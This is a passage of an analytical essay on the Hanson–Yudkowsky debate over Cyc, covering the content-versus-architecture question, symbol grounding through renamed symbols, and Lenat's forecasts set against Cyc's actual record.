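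Babies are the obvious counterexample, since they seem to start with nothing and learn a great deal. Lenat and Feigenbaum raised this objection themselves and replied that evolution has given babies brains whose architecture is well suited to learning simple facts about the world, and senses that filter data for edges, shapes and motion before it reaches the brain. This may well be true, but it weakens their case because it credits architecture with starting the first stage of learning. Hanson could answer that whatever evolution built into the brain is part of humanity's inherited content, in his broad sense of the word. Content may then still be the bottleneck, but the missing content would include things that nobody at Cyc was typing in.

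Yudkowsky also explained Eurisko's stall in terms of missing knowledge, since by insight he meant very general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that most of the power comes from specific knowledge and that general methods alone don't narrow a search enough. Both sides could therefore say that Eurisko knew too little, but they disagreed about whether it lacked a few general pieces of knowledge or a million specific ones. Hanson overlooked some of this disagreement when he doubted that Lenat would reject any of the main points in Yudkowsky's five posts. One of those points, in Hanson's summary, was that elegant mathematical methods work much better than ad hoc logics. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had criticized colleagues for hoping to find "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought", a few formulas that would do for intelligence what Maxwell's did for electricity and magnetism.

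The argument that people must type knowledge in is weaker than the argument that programs need it. A program without common sense can't read well, but it may still learn something by reading badly. It might fail on "The box is in the pen" and yet learn from easier sentences that farmers keep pigs in pens, which would help it with the harder sentence later. Children do something like this, since they acquire language and common sense together without anyone entering either by hand. Lenat considered whether a program could do this from the statistics of text, and he wrote in 1995 that word frequencies and co-occurrences do not resolve such ambiguities.

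Large language models, which learn from patterns in huge amounts of text, are strong evidence against him on this point. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Stephen Wolfram agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world. But he observed that language models have picked up much common sense from what people write, and suspected that they could now generate a great many of the statements people had typed into Cyc. He added that they may be far less efficient than a system based on explicit logic, and perhaps less reliable. Wolfram built a large knowledge system of his own on different principles and never managed to try Cyc, so he wasn't a neutral or fully informed judge of it. But his observation about language models doesn't depend on having used Cyc. If it is right, people don't have to type in the content an AI needs, even if it needs an enormous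 amount.

Hanson's point about sharing is easier to defend. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a program that schedules the machines in a factory. Its builders ask experts what information the scheduling requires and leave out the rest. If somebody drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine can still be used for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. The program can't work this out because it has no information about the base plate. Connecting it to other expert systems doesn't help much, because each system's builders simplified the world differently. A common store of general knowledge would give these systems something to fall back on.

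But a shared store creates problems that grow with its size. Lenat said in 2021 that his team took about five years to accept that the knowledge base as a whole could not be consistent, and that they had to settle for consistency within each context. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects mostly rewrote their own code and used little of one another's content. He compared them to species, which exchange genes only among their own members. Hanson replied afterwards that academic incentives were partly responsible, because it is hard to publish small changes to a large project. Sharing may be valuable even though researchers have little reason to do it. In that case, the fact that few of them adopted Cyc's knowledge is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems.

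Hanson also appealed to Lenat's authority in arguing with Yudkowsky, who admired Eurisko but dismissed Lenat's next project, Cyc. The appeal has some force because by 1987 Eurisko had run for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields, and nobody knew more than Lenat about where it got stuck. Hanson asked only that people seriously consider the lesson Lenat drew.

But Lenat's diagnosis had changed over the years. He had first blamed AM's heuristics and then its representation of concepts. In the January 1983 abstract of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (reproduced in the 2023 blog post *Doug Lenat*), Lenat and Brown still considered the search for a suitable representation "just as serious a contributor to the bottleneck" as the tools for getting knowledge out of people and into machines. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum were writing that Eurisko was ultimately limited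 by the lack of a massive amount of common knowledge, not by processor time, as they had expected, or by the need to learn new representations, as they had hoped.

Lenat based all three diagnoses on watching small programs stop producing new ideas, which would happen whichever diagnosis was true. The third may be the best, but by 1987 he was also running a large project that made sense only if it was correct. Yudkowsky could reasonably trust Lenat's reports of what Eurisko did and give much less weight to his explanation of why it stopped.

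### Better minds in a forest

When the two men debated in person in 2011, Hanson cited Lenat again but relied more on comparisons. He returned to his analogy between minds and cities and predicted that a better-designed city in the desert would attract few people from New York, because a city's value comes mostly from the many people in it and the many specific things they do.

Yudkowsky answered that people have no experience of competing with a mind of a different design, because all their allies and rivals have had the same mental machinery. In a species that reproduces sexually, a complex piece of machinery that takes ten genes to build can't be present in only half the population. If each gene were present in half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of it, or about 0.1%, would have the complete set. Only other animals show what a difference in architecture does. Chimpanzees have nearly the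 same brain areas as humans, and some skills that humans lack, such as using a branch to draw ants out of an anthill. Yet there is no branch of science in which they do better than humans because they have more of the relevant content. Architecture let humans outcompete every other species, even though those species had a head start of millions of years.

Hanson granted that humans were outcompeting every other species, but said that nobody knows how much of this is due to architecture. He argued that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, which few animals are. In his view, humans became so powerful because they could accumulate culture and had done so for perhaps a million years. He then imagined a group of humans with some improvements to their mental architecture, living in a forest, isolated from everyone else. He expected ordinary humans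 to outcompete this group because it would lack the accumulated base of civilization.

Hanson's argument seems right for modest improvements. A few hundred people who are somewhat better at learning wouldn't reinvent metallurgy, medicine and electronics before the rest of the world moved further ahead. But the outcome depends on the size of the improvement, which Hanson left open. Yudkowsky replied that the arrival of humans cut the time needed to generate content from millions of years to something on the order of hours, and that one or two further insights might have a similar effect. If the people in the forest learned thousands of times faster than everyone else, their late start wouldn't hold them back for long.

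Hanson's comparison also depends on the isolation of the people in the forest, who can't read anyone's books. The AI Yudkowsky described in the same debate would absorb a large amount of information from the internet. If it can do that, it doesn't need to rediscover what humanity already knows, and Hanson's comparison fails. But if it knows too little to understand what it finds, it is as isolated as the people in the forest. Lenat had raised the same question, whether a machine knows enough to understand what it reads, with his example of the police and the demonstrators. Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't settle it in their discussion of chimpanzees.

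### Hanson's restatement of 2011

A few days after the debate, in a post of 3 July 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He still saw no need for a big architectural advantage to explain why humans dominate chimpanzees. Language, free hands and wider ranges had made human culture more precise, more portable and more useful, and culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support of this kind. He then gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are quite rare:

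- Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small innovations.
- The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth without any immediate jump in the population the world could support, and the key in each case seems to have been better ways to spread innovations.
- Older AI researchers say that newly proposed architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
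- Lenat, whose Eurisko was the system Yudkowsky most respected for its architecture, had concluded from it that the main obstacle is content.
- Most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The big recent ones came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year.

Only Lenat's conclusion directly supports the bottleneck claim. The points about innovation, economic history and older researchers are relevant to the few-insights claim instead. The remark about hardware largely credits computing power. Hanson now expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". He also cited an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig for the view that masses of data beat elegant theories. That view favours content over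 architecture but doesn't support entering the content by hand.

Hanson was more cautious about Cyc than he had been in 2008. He wrote that it had a lot of content but still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might not have enough yet or that "perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format". He didn't mention the possibility that content was never the main obstacle. Format is a matter of representation, which Guha and Lenat had counted as part of the "empty AIR" that researchers could tinker with forever to little effect. If the wrong format could make decades of collected content useless for learning, then at least one part of AIR was very important. That would bring Hanson much closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint that nobody can get knowledge into a computer the way Cyc's staff were trying to.

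## Yudkowsky's argument that Cyc held no real knowledge

Yudkowsky never set out his case against Cyc in one place. Parts of it are in his comments under Hanson's post, in a passage of "Recursive Self-Improvement" from the same day, and in the five earlier posts whose titles he had given Hanson. Together they amount to this argument:

1. A statement stored in a program is knowledge about something only if the program also has machinery that connects the statement to that thing. The machinery might recognise the thing, predict what it will do, or work out further statements about it.
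2. Cyc has no such machinery. Its statements seem to be about the world because the staff gave the symbols English names, and human readers supply the rest.
3. Cyc therefore knows nothing about the real world, and more statements of the same kind would not change this.
4. Cyc also lacks most of the other abilities a mind needs, among them probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, sensing and acting.

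Steps 1 to 3 cover Yudkowsky's claim that Cyc's symbols are empty, and step 4 covers his claim that Cyc lacks whole faculties. He made both claims in the same paragraph, but either could be true without the other. A programmer could attach a probability to every assertion in Cyc without making its symbols any less empty. Connecting the symbol for cats to a camera and a program that recognises cats would give that symbol something to refer to, but Cyc would be no better at making decisions.

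### McDermott's complaint about names

The complaint about English names is older than Cyc. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of three mistakes that AI researchers make and admitted to making them himself, according to Ireson-Paine's later summary of the same title. One was the "wishful mnemonic", where a programmer names part of a program after what it ought to do. Calling a procedure "understand" doesn't make it understand anything, but the name can easily fool the programmer. McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a".

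Yudkowsky quoted McDermott's example and his remedy in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). The example is a semantic network, a diagram in which labelled links join named concepts, with a link stating that happiness is a state of mind:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

In the entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), neither symbol contains anything except its name. McDermott advised programmers to put gensyms, which are meaningless machine-generated names, in key places and see whether they still admired the system. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the entry reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which in his words "looks much more dubious".

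Yudkowsky changed this test twice. In the 2007 post, he imagined renaming every symbol and asked whether anybody could still work out what G1071(G1072, G1073) was about. It might be about hamburgers, apples or happiness, and if someone deletes the English names, he wrote, "they don't grow back". In his 2008 comments to Hanson, he asked instead what the program could still do after the renaming.

These are different tests, and a program can do well on one and badly on another. McDermott wanted to know whether the names had fooled the programmer. The 2007 version is about whether the rest of the program determines what its symbols refer to, and the 2008 version is about what the program can do.

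### Renaming Paris and France

An inference engine can combine three assertions, again in simplified notation: Paris is the capital of France, the capital of a country is located in that country, and places in France use the euro. From the first two, it derives that Paris is in France. With the third, it derives that Paris uses the euro.

Every name can be replaced with a numbered symbol. "Is the capital of" becomes G0421, Paris G0422, France G0423, "is located in" G0424, "uses the currency" G0425 and the euro G0426. The last column of the table gives a second interpretation of these symbols.

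| After renaming | Intended reading | Another true reading |
|---|---|---|
| G0421(G0422, G0423) | Paris is the capital of France | Princess Beatrice was the youngest child of Queen Victoria |
| If G0421(*x*, *y*), then G0424(*x*, *y*) | The capital of a country is in that country | The youngest child of a person is a child of that person |
| If G0424(*x*, G0423), then G0425(*x*, G0426) | Places in France use the euro | Every child of Queen Victoria had Prince Albert as father |
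| *Derived:* G0424(G0422, G0423) | Paris is in France | Beatrice was a child of Queen Victoria |
| *Derived:* G0425(G0422, G0426) | Paris uses the euro | Beatrice had Prince Albert as father |

The engine still draws both inferences. It substitutes G0422 for *x* and G0423 for *y*, just as it did with Paris and France, because it only checks which names match.

Nobody who sees only the first column can tell whether the program is about European geography or the British royal family, since every line is true on either reading. A person who sees the English version immediately thinks of a large city with a river and a metro, but the three assertions include none of that, not even the fact that Paris is a city.

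In one sense, the 2008 version of the test is too easy to pass. Any program works just as well after its internal symbols are consistently renamed, as long as some part of it still translates the user's word "Paris" into G0422 and the answer back into English. The test can detect something only if that translation is also removed, but then nobody can ask the program about Paris or use its conclusions.

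### Why Deep Blue passes

Yudkowsky wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, "remains invariant under this exercise". He didn't explain why, and the obvious reason, that renaming internal symbols doesn't affect how a program runs, would apply equally to Cyc.

A better reason is that Deep Blue contains everything that makes a bishop a bishop. If a programmer renamed the bishop G0500, the code would still move it along diagonals, the search would still look ahead to the resulting positions, and the program would still find checkmate. Even if someone also scrambled the names of the squares in its output, a chess player who watched a few games could work out what each name referred to, because a bishop is just a piece that starts, moves and captures in a certain way.

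Yudkowsky made one concession to Cyc, and it fits the same reasoning. He thought Cyc might genuinely understand the word "four" and could check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, though nothing on the order of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). A number is what it is because of its relations to other numbers, so a program can contain all there is to being four. Paris's relations to France and the euro, however, are a very small part of what Paris is.

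The test measures how much of a subject a program contains, rather than how much its readers already know. That is worth measuring, but the test favours formal subjects such as chess, where the whole subject can fit inside the program. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since a dictionary on a computer would fail completely and still be useful. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this when he said that Cyc might be an interesting startup as a search engine, although he wouldn't invest in it.

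### Conversation under renaming

Hanson objected that "conversation is action" and that a person whose words were all scrambled would also fail the test. He granted that conversing is a limited ability and that other ways of acting greatly expand what one can do and know.

He was right that failing the test doesn't prove ignorance, but a person could recover. Someone who wakes up in a country where they don't know the language still recognises bread, so they can point at a loaf and learn the word from the baker. Cyc, as Yudkowsky described it, has nothing outside its symbols to connect a new word to. Conversation in gensyms would only give it more relations between gensyms, so somebody would have to type the English names in again.

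Hanson could have made his reply stronger. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from other people and have never checked. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell them apart. Perhaps Cyc's symbols refer to things in the same way, through the staff who typed them and the users who act on the answers. Yudkowsky could reply that Putnam had a great deal of working mental machinery for thinking about trees in general and lacked only the ability to tell these two apart. But that reply makes knowledge a matter of degree, so it would be too simple to call Cyc's knowledge "fake".

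### The machinery behind a word

Two of the five posts describe what Yudkowsky thought was missing. In *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles* (2008), he asked readers to imagine a hotel whose lamps have triangular lightbulbs. As far as he could tell, his mind first pictured a pyramid with sharp edges, then smoothed the edges, and then pictured a triangular loop of fluorescent tube. This all happened before he thought anything in words.

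The word "apple" takes up five bytes, but drawing an apple takes far more data. Yudkowsky compared words to pointers in a computer program, which hold only the memory address of the real data. He also cited experiments in which people judge whether they could turn one object to match another. The time they take grows in proportion to the angle of the turn, which is much easier to explain if people rotate a picture in their heads at a constant speed than if they compare lists of features.

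Yudkowsky argued that people can combine concepts in ways they never have before. Given suitable rules, Cyc's engine could derive that a triangular light bulb has three corners. But it would need another rule to conclude that a manufacturer would probably round them off, and another for the next odd combination.

This doesn't mean that knowledge has to be in pictures. Commenters on the post discussed people who say they have no mental images. One commenter had known a chess champion of California who said he couldn't visualise anything but could play blindfolded by remembering which squares attacked which. He clearly had some machinery for chess, and it seems to have worked on relations between squares, which are closer to what Cyc uses than mental images are.

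In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky retold a scene from an old science fiction programme. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, find the lever that makes it do so, pull the lever off the bridge and install it in their own ship. Yudkowsky argued that a programmer who types "apple is-a fruit" into a knowledge base has done the same thing. When one person writes "apple" to another, the word activates machinery in the reader's brain for seeing, holding and eating apples, which is very similar to the machinery in the writer's. People overlook this machinery because, unlike the words, it is always there.

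The second half of that post bears on Lenat's plan for Cyc to learn by reading once it knew enough. An animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold needs more complex genes than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a connection from that sense to its fur. Learning is a conditional response too. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who doubts how much machinery it takes should try sending a lizard to college. A program that learns from what it reads would therefore need more machinery than one that only stores statements, and typing in more statements doesn't add that machinery. Lenat agreed that Cyc would need methods of learning but thought researchers already had good enough ones, so the two men disagreed about how hard it is to build a learner, which is a separate question from whether Cyc's symbols have meaning.

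### Can enough assertions fix a meaning?

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky wrote that without the brain's hidden algorithms there is "only a tape recorder playing back human words". He added that fake knowledge does nothing, whether there is a small amount of it or a huge amount programmed in at huge expense. Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted the opposite in 1987. Each of their main hypotheses included a threshold at which a system's intelligence would change in kind.

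A natural defence of Cyc is that although three assertions leave its symbols open to many interpretations, a million leave very few. Yudkowsky mocked this argument in *Artificial Addition* (2007), but it is better than his parody, in which imaginary philosophers maintain that the symbol for thirty-seven needs no internal structure because its network of relations to other numbers gives it its meaning.

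Contrary to what Yudkowsky wrote, names deleted from a knowledge base can sometimes be recovered from the relations that remain. Suppose a knowledge base lists every land border between countries, not counting overseas territories, with all the names replaced by gensyms. Only two countries have two neighbours that border no other country: Italy, which surrounds San Marino and Vatican City, and Indonesia, which borders Papua New Guinea and East Timor. Italy has six neighbours and Indonesia has three, so it's easy to tell which gensym is Italy. Of Italy's other four neighbours, only France has a neighbour that borders no other country, Monaco. If the knowledge base also lists capitals, the symbol paired with France is Paris.

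To recover them, though, someone needed an atlas and had to guess that one of the gensyms meant "borders". A more general argument, which Putnam gave in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that axioms can't do the whole job by themselves. Let π be any rearrangement of the things in the world, for instance one that swaps Paris with a particular cherry and leaves everything else alone. Reinterpret each name *c* as standing for π(*c*), and each relation *R* as a new relation *R*′ with

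$$R'(\pi(a), \pi(b)) \text{ holds exactly when } R(a, b) \text{ holds.}$$

Every assertion that was true before is still true, no matter how many there are, but "Paris" now refers to a cherry. People reject this interpretation because it makes "is the capital of" a bizarre relation between a cherry and France. They can do so because they already have an idea of which relations are natural, which the assertions don't contain.

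Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a person who believes that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds. Davidson argued that this person has no beliefs about beavers, not even false ones. Yudkowsky used the example to show how little people may know about something they have only heard about. But it also suggests that beliefs are about beavers partly because most of them are correct, and Cyc's staff were typing in correct statements about beavers.

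The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. He noted that people can decipher ancient languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses, through learned and innate detectors for features of objects, and building other symbols from that set. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, once told that a zebra is a striped horse, will recognise the first zebra they see.

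If Harnad is right, the number of symbols that need such a connection may be small. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2016) treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the others. Cyc's assertions could then have been useful knowledge for a system that got that 1% from another source. Hanson made a similar argument in his original post, where he expected later AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into their own representations.

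Large language models, which learn mostly from text, have made the question practical. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. But Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried the equivalent of the border puzzle on neural networks. They tried to match one network's representations of images with another's representations of words, using only the distances within each set. The matching worked in many small problems. The relations between words evidently carry a good deal of information about what the words refer to, although using that information again required something outside the text, in this case the images.

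Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The models' ratings were closest to people's on non-sensory qualities, less close on sensory ones, and least close on those connected with moving the body. Models also trained on images came closer on visual qualities. This suggests that text grounds some meanings fairly well and others badly. It counts against Yudkowsky's unqualified claim that nobody can get knowledge into a computer as text-like symbols, but it only partly supports Cyc, whose staff typed in far fewer relations than a language model extracts from its training text.

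### Knowledge a system can work out again

Besides asking what a symbol refers to, Yudkowsky asked whether a system could recover a piece of knowledge after losing it. *Artificial Addition*, his parable about this, is set in a world where people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a giant table of sums that experts typed in for numbers up to a hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. Some researchers want to store enough sums to cover arithmetical common sense, and others want a machine that can learn the sums by watching apples or reading the Web, but nobody tries to find out what addition is.

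The table grows too fast to be a workable way to add. It needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 100, and 1,002,001 to cover every pair up to 1,000, which happens to be about the number of rules Lenat first expected Cyc to need. A child who learns the hundred sums of two single digits, and how to carry, can add numbers of any length.

In *Truly Part Of You*, published a day later, Yudkowsky turned this into a rule for people as well as machines. The rule is to ask whether you could regenerate a belief if somebody deleted it from your mind. He thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost all the proofs. But a person who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so could get that belief back only by asking a physicist. He called it a terrible danger to tell an AI facts it could not learn for itself.

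Cyc does better on this test than the imaginary calculators. If someone deletes the statement that a particular piece is peanut butter, the engine can derive it again from the rule about halves. But on Yudkowsky's account, Cyc could not regenerate the rule itself. People form the rule by watching others cut things up and can adjust it when they meet a new kind of object, whereas Cyc would need a member of staff to enter or change it.

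The test is unfair for other kinds of knowledge. Nobody can work out through understanding alone that the capital of France is Paris and not Lyon, so a person who forgets it has to look it up. A commenter on the post made this point about foreign languages, where the word for "desk" can't be derived from anything else. The test therefore counts seriously against Cyc's common-sense rules but not against its geography. Lenat and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether common sense as a whole is more like addition or more like a list of capitals. Typing in the results is a waste of time if a few principles generate nearly all of it, but if it is mostly a long list of particulars, somebody or something has to collect them.

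### What logic leaves out

The remaining post, on the nature of logic, is from November 2008 and focuses more on the faculties such a program lacks than on empty symbols. Yudkowsky imagined a database containing the rule that all humans are mortal. A person sees Socrates about to drink hemlock, decides from his shape and clothes that he is human, and types this in. The program derives that Socrates is mortal. The person reads the answer, understands that it refers to the man with the cup, decides that he would rather Socrates lived, makes a plan and knocks the cup away. Yudkowsky conceded that the program had done some of the mental work, but only a tiny part. He argued that the person even had to decide when to ask whether Socrates was mortal, because logic does not rank the conclusions one could draw.

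He also argued that logic is the wrong mathematics for most everyday knowledge. A valid deduction preserves truth, so it can run to a million steps if the premises are certain. This is useful for checking the design of a computer chip. But suppose that each step relies on a new premise that is true 999 times out of 1,000, independently of the rest. The chance that all the premises are true is

- 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% after ten steps,
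- 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after a thousand steps, and
- practically zero after a million.

Everyday reasoning also requires people to withdraw conclusions. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but weaker evidence if there has just been an earthquake. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each has a one in a thousand chance of happening on a given night, and either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary is about 50%. After news of an earthquake, it falls back to 0.1%. But if the police have caught a burglar in the house, it stays near 100% even after news of an earthquake.

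Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, give all three answers by the same rules. Yudkowsky contrasted them with the many special logics that researchers had invented for drawing conclusions and withdrawing them. Cyc's default assertions, with their arguments for and against, belong roughly with those logics.

Yudkowsky's claim that Cyc lacked certain faculties is a criticism of its machinery, and it would apply even if each of Cyc's symbols were perfectly connected to the world. If he was right, the remedy would be to add those faculties, perhaps around the existing knowledge base. Only his other claim, that Cyc's symbols were empty, justifies the word "fake", because it would mean there was no knowledge to build around.

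### Chimpanzees and weak abilities

After Hanson's reply about conversation, Yudkowsky compared Cyc to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA (his figure), and a trainer can teach one to hold up three signs in a row, reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France". But nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky argued that a chimpanzee's mental architecture is hugely more sophisticated than Cyc's, so it would be absurd to think Cyc understands what the chimpanzee can't.

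The signs illustrate well the difference between producing a sentence and knowing what it means. Yudkowsky's step from chimpanzees to Cyc is weaker, because he assumes that whatever a sophisticated architecture can't do, a simpler one can't do either. A pocket calculator is far simpler than a chimpanzee but much better at long division. Hanson made a similar argument and added that AI researchers shouldn't limit themselves to what chimpanzees can do.

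Yudkowsky could accept the calculator example and still say that understanding capitals is different, because it draws on general abilities that humans have and chimpanzees lack. But then his argument depends on that claim about capitals, and the chimpanzee example does little to support it. Cyc and the chimpanzee also fail in different ways. With the right rules, Cyc's engine would conclude that Paris uses the euro, which a chimpanzee given the signs won't do. A chimpanzee taken to Paris would see the streets, avoid the traffic and look for food, none of which Cyc could do.

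Lenat's stated aim makes the comparison even less relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he wrote that his goal was to amplify human cognition rather than understand it, as cars let people travel faster than their muscles could carry them. An amplifier can leave much of the understanding to its user. That is a fair defence of Cyc as a tool, but not of the larger hope that it would one day read and learn without help.

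Hanson advised researchers to be opportunistic and develop whichever weak abilities have the best chance of leading to stronger ones. Yudkowsky would have denied that Cyc's way of answering encyclopedia questions was a weak ability of this kind. A tape recorder is not a weak conversationalist, since better recordings never turn into conversation. But unlike a tape recorder, an inference engine can produce statements that nobody entered, such as that Paris uses the euro. Cyc therefore had at least a weak ability to reason, and renaming its symbols could not show how far that ability would lead.

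## Cyc's record and how fairly each side described it

In November 1995, Lenat reported that Cyc had taken a person-century of work, or a hundred years of one person's labour, over eleven years. The staff had entered about a million assertions by hand, using some 100,000 basic concepts, and Cyc had derived and stored millions more. Lenat had planned for Cyc to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s.

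*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu 2025) puts the project's totals after four decades at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu collected the figures from talks, press reports and company papers because Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the project, published little. The figures are probably as good as an outsider can get, but most of them originally came from Lenat and his staff.

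### Totals and forecasts

Up to 1995 the staff entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Over the rest of the project they entered about 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had taken over most of the learning, the rate should have risen far more. The comparison is crude because many of the later person-years went into work for customers, and because the team had already claimed about a million assertions around 1990, before it changed the formal language and entered its knowledge again. Lenat also called the exact number of assertions a red herring.

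The dollar cost per assertion fell more steeply. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, or about $40 for each of the roughly 1.5 million assertions it had a year earlier. The later 28.5 million assertions cost about $140 million, or about $5 each. A defender of Cyc could take this as a sign that existing knowledge had begun to make new knowledge cheaper to add.

But the newer assertions may have been easier to enter, and a shift from general rules to specific facts could account for the whole fall. Lenat estimated that a general rule took about 80 minutes to enter, including discussion and testing. A lightly trained intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour into a terrorism database that Cycorp built in the 2000s, and most of those assertions were facts about particular people and groups.

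Lenat's forecasts are easier to check, because most of them had dates:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The staff encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993 | By 1990 the team had turned to the common sense that encyclopedias leave out |
| 1989 | Cyc learns mostly by itself from about 1994 | It didn't |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006 about half of the sentences that Cycorp's software gathered for Cyc were correct |
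| 2001 | Internet volunteers add ten million assertions in 2002, and Cyc has 100 million by 2007 | Cyc had about 15 million in 2016 |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done, and most of what remains to add is specialist knowledge | In 2023 people still checked each new assertion by hand |

Lenat made these forecasts in journals and magazines, and all but the last had failed by the time Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc. The missed dates show that he was a poor judge of how far off the critical mass was, which weakens Hanson's appeal to his authority, but they don't refute his theory.

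### Reviewers and visitors

In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a set of reviews of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book on Cyc. Tuttle (1993), for example, is a 28-page review of that book and Ernest Davis's textbook *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*. The reviewers were judging the book, so they did not score the program.

Guha and Lenat's reply, "Re: CycLing Paper Reviews", matters more to the later dispute. It is the source of the passage about "empty AIR" that Hanson added to his 2008 post. Guha and Lenat also wrote that the most promising short-term uses of Cyc were smarter spreadsheets, better access to a mixed set of databases, and directed marketing, rather than traditional AI problems. This was a modest list for the first years, and Liu points out that Cyc's known uses three decades later still look much like it.

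A year later Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, became one of the few independent experts to put questions to Cyc directly. After one short session, he told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. He said it had the standard serving size of soup but not the fact that people die without food.

*Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a 2001 mailing-list post, reports more of his findings. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink. It also had no general rule that food and drink normally exclude each other. The staff had written such a rule for occupations, which saved them from writing a million specific ones. Nobody had thought to write one for food and drink, so Cyc could not rule out drinking bread or any other food.

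Once somebody notices such a gap, they can fill it in minutes, but nobody has a list of the gaps. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) describes the same difficulty in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's statements that are true, and Davis supposed that Cyc's was close to 100% because people had written its statements by hand. Recall is the share of all the relevant truths that the system contains. Nobody can measure Cyc's recall, because nobody knows what common sense consists of.

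Pratt's session was brief, and the version he saw had about a third of the assertions Cyc had by the time of the magazine interview. His questions were still the right kind for testing Lenat's theory. The 2001 post contrasts them with a Pentagon test in which Cyc's trainers entered 300 pages of data and people then asked about that material. Cyc was apparently very good at this sort of task, combining facts it had and finding inconsistencies between databases. But the test supplied the relevant knowledge first, while Lenat's plan depended on what Cyc already contained when somebody asked about something new.

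Other critics looked at Cyc's design. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, called Cyc "monumental but controversial" and put the effort at two person-centuries, twice the figure Lenat had given a year earlier. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, examined Lenat and Guha's solutions to four old philosophical problems and found the solutions disappointing. The problems were substance, causality, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

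According to an anecdote from Cyc's early years, the staff had told Cyc that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Lenat's policy for problems like this one, the problem of substance, was to cover the common cases with several small theories and not wait for a general solution. That may be sensible engineering, but it means somebody may have to add a rule for each unusual case.

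### Tests that outsiders set

Lenat ended his 1995 report by asking whether applications needed something like Cyc. He answered that nobody knew and that "the question will be settled empirically". Two outside programmes made some progress towards settling it before 2008.

The first was High Performance Knowledge Bases, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the late 1990s. Cycorp took part. Teams built knowledge bases on subjects such as international crises and how an army can get past a destroyed bridge, then had to use them to answer questions. One aim was to test whether existing knowledge makes a new system quicker to build, as Hanson argued in the practical half of his case for a shared store.

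*Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems* (1999), by Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, studied reuse in the programme's first year. Some kinds of existing knowledge proved more useful than others, and how much the builders reused depended on several factors. This is qualified support for sharing knowledge, well short of the large saving Lenat hoped for.

It is also hard to estimate from reuse how much time the store saves. A natural way to measure reuse is to count how many of the terms in each new assertion the store already contains. If a new rule about oil embargoes uses eight terms and six are already there, the store has supplied 75% of them. But a builder first has to find those six terms and check that they mean what the new rule needs, which can take longer than inventing new ones. Measuring the time saved directly would require giving the same task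 to similar teams with and without the store.

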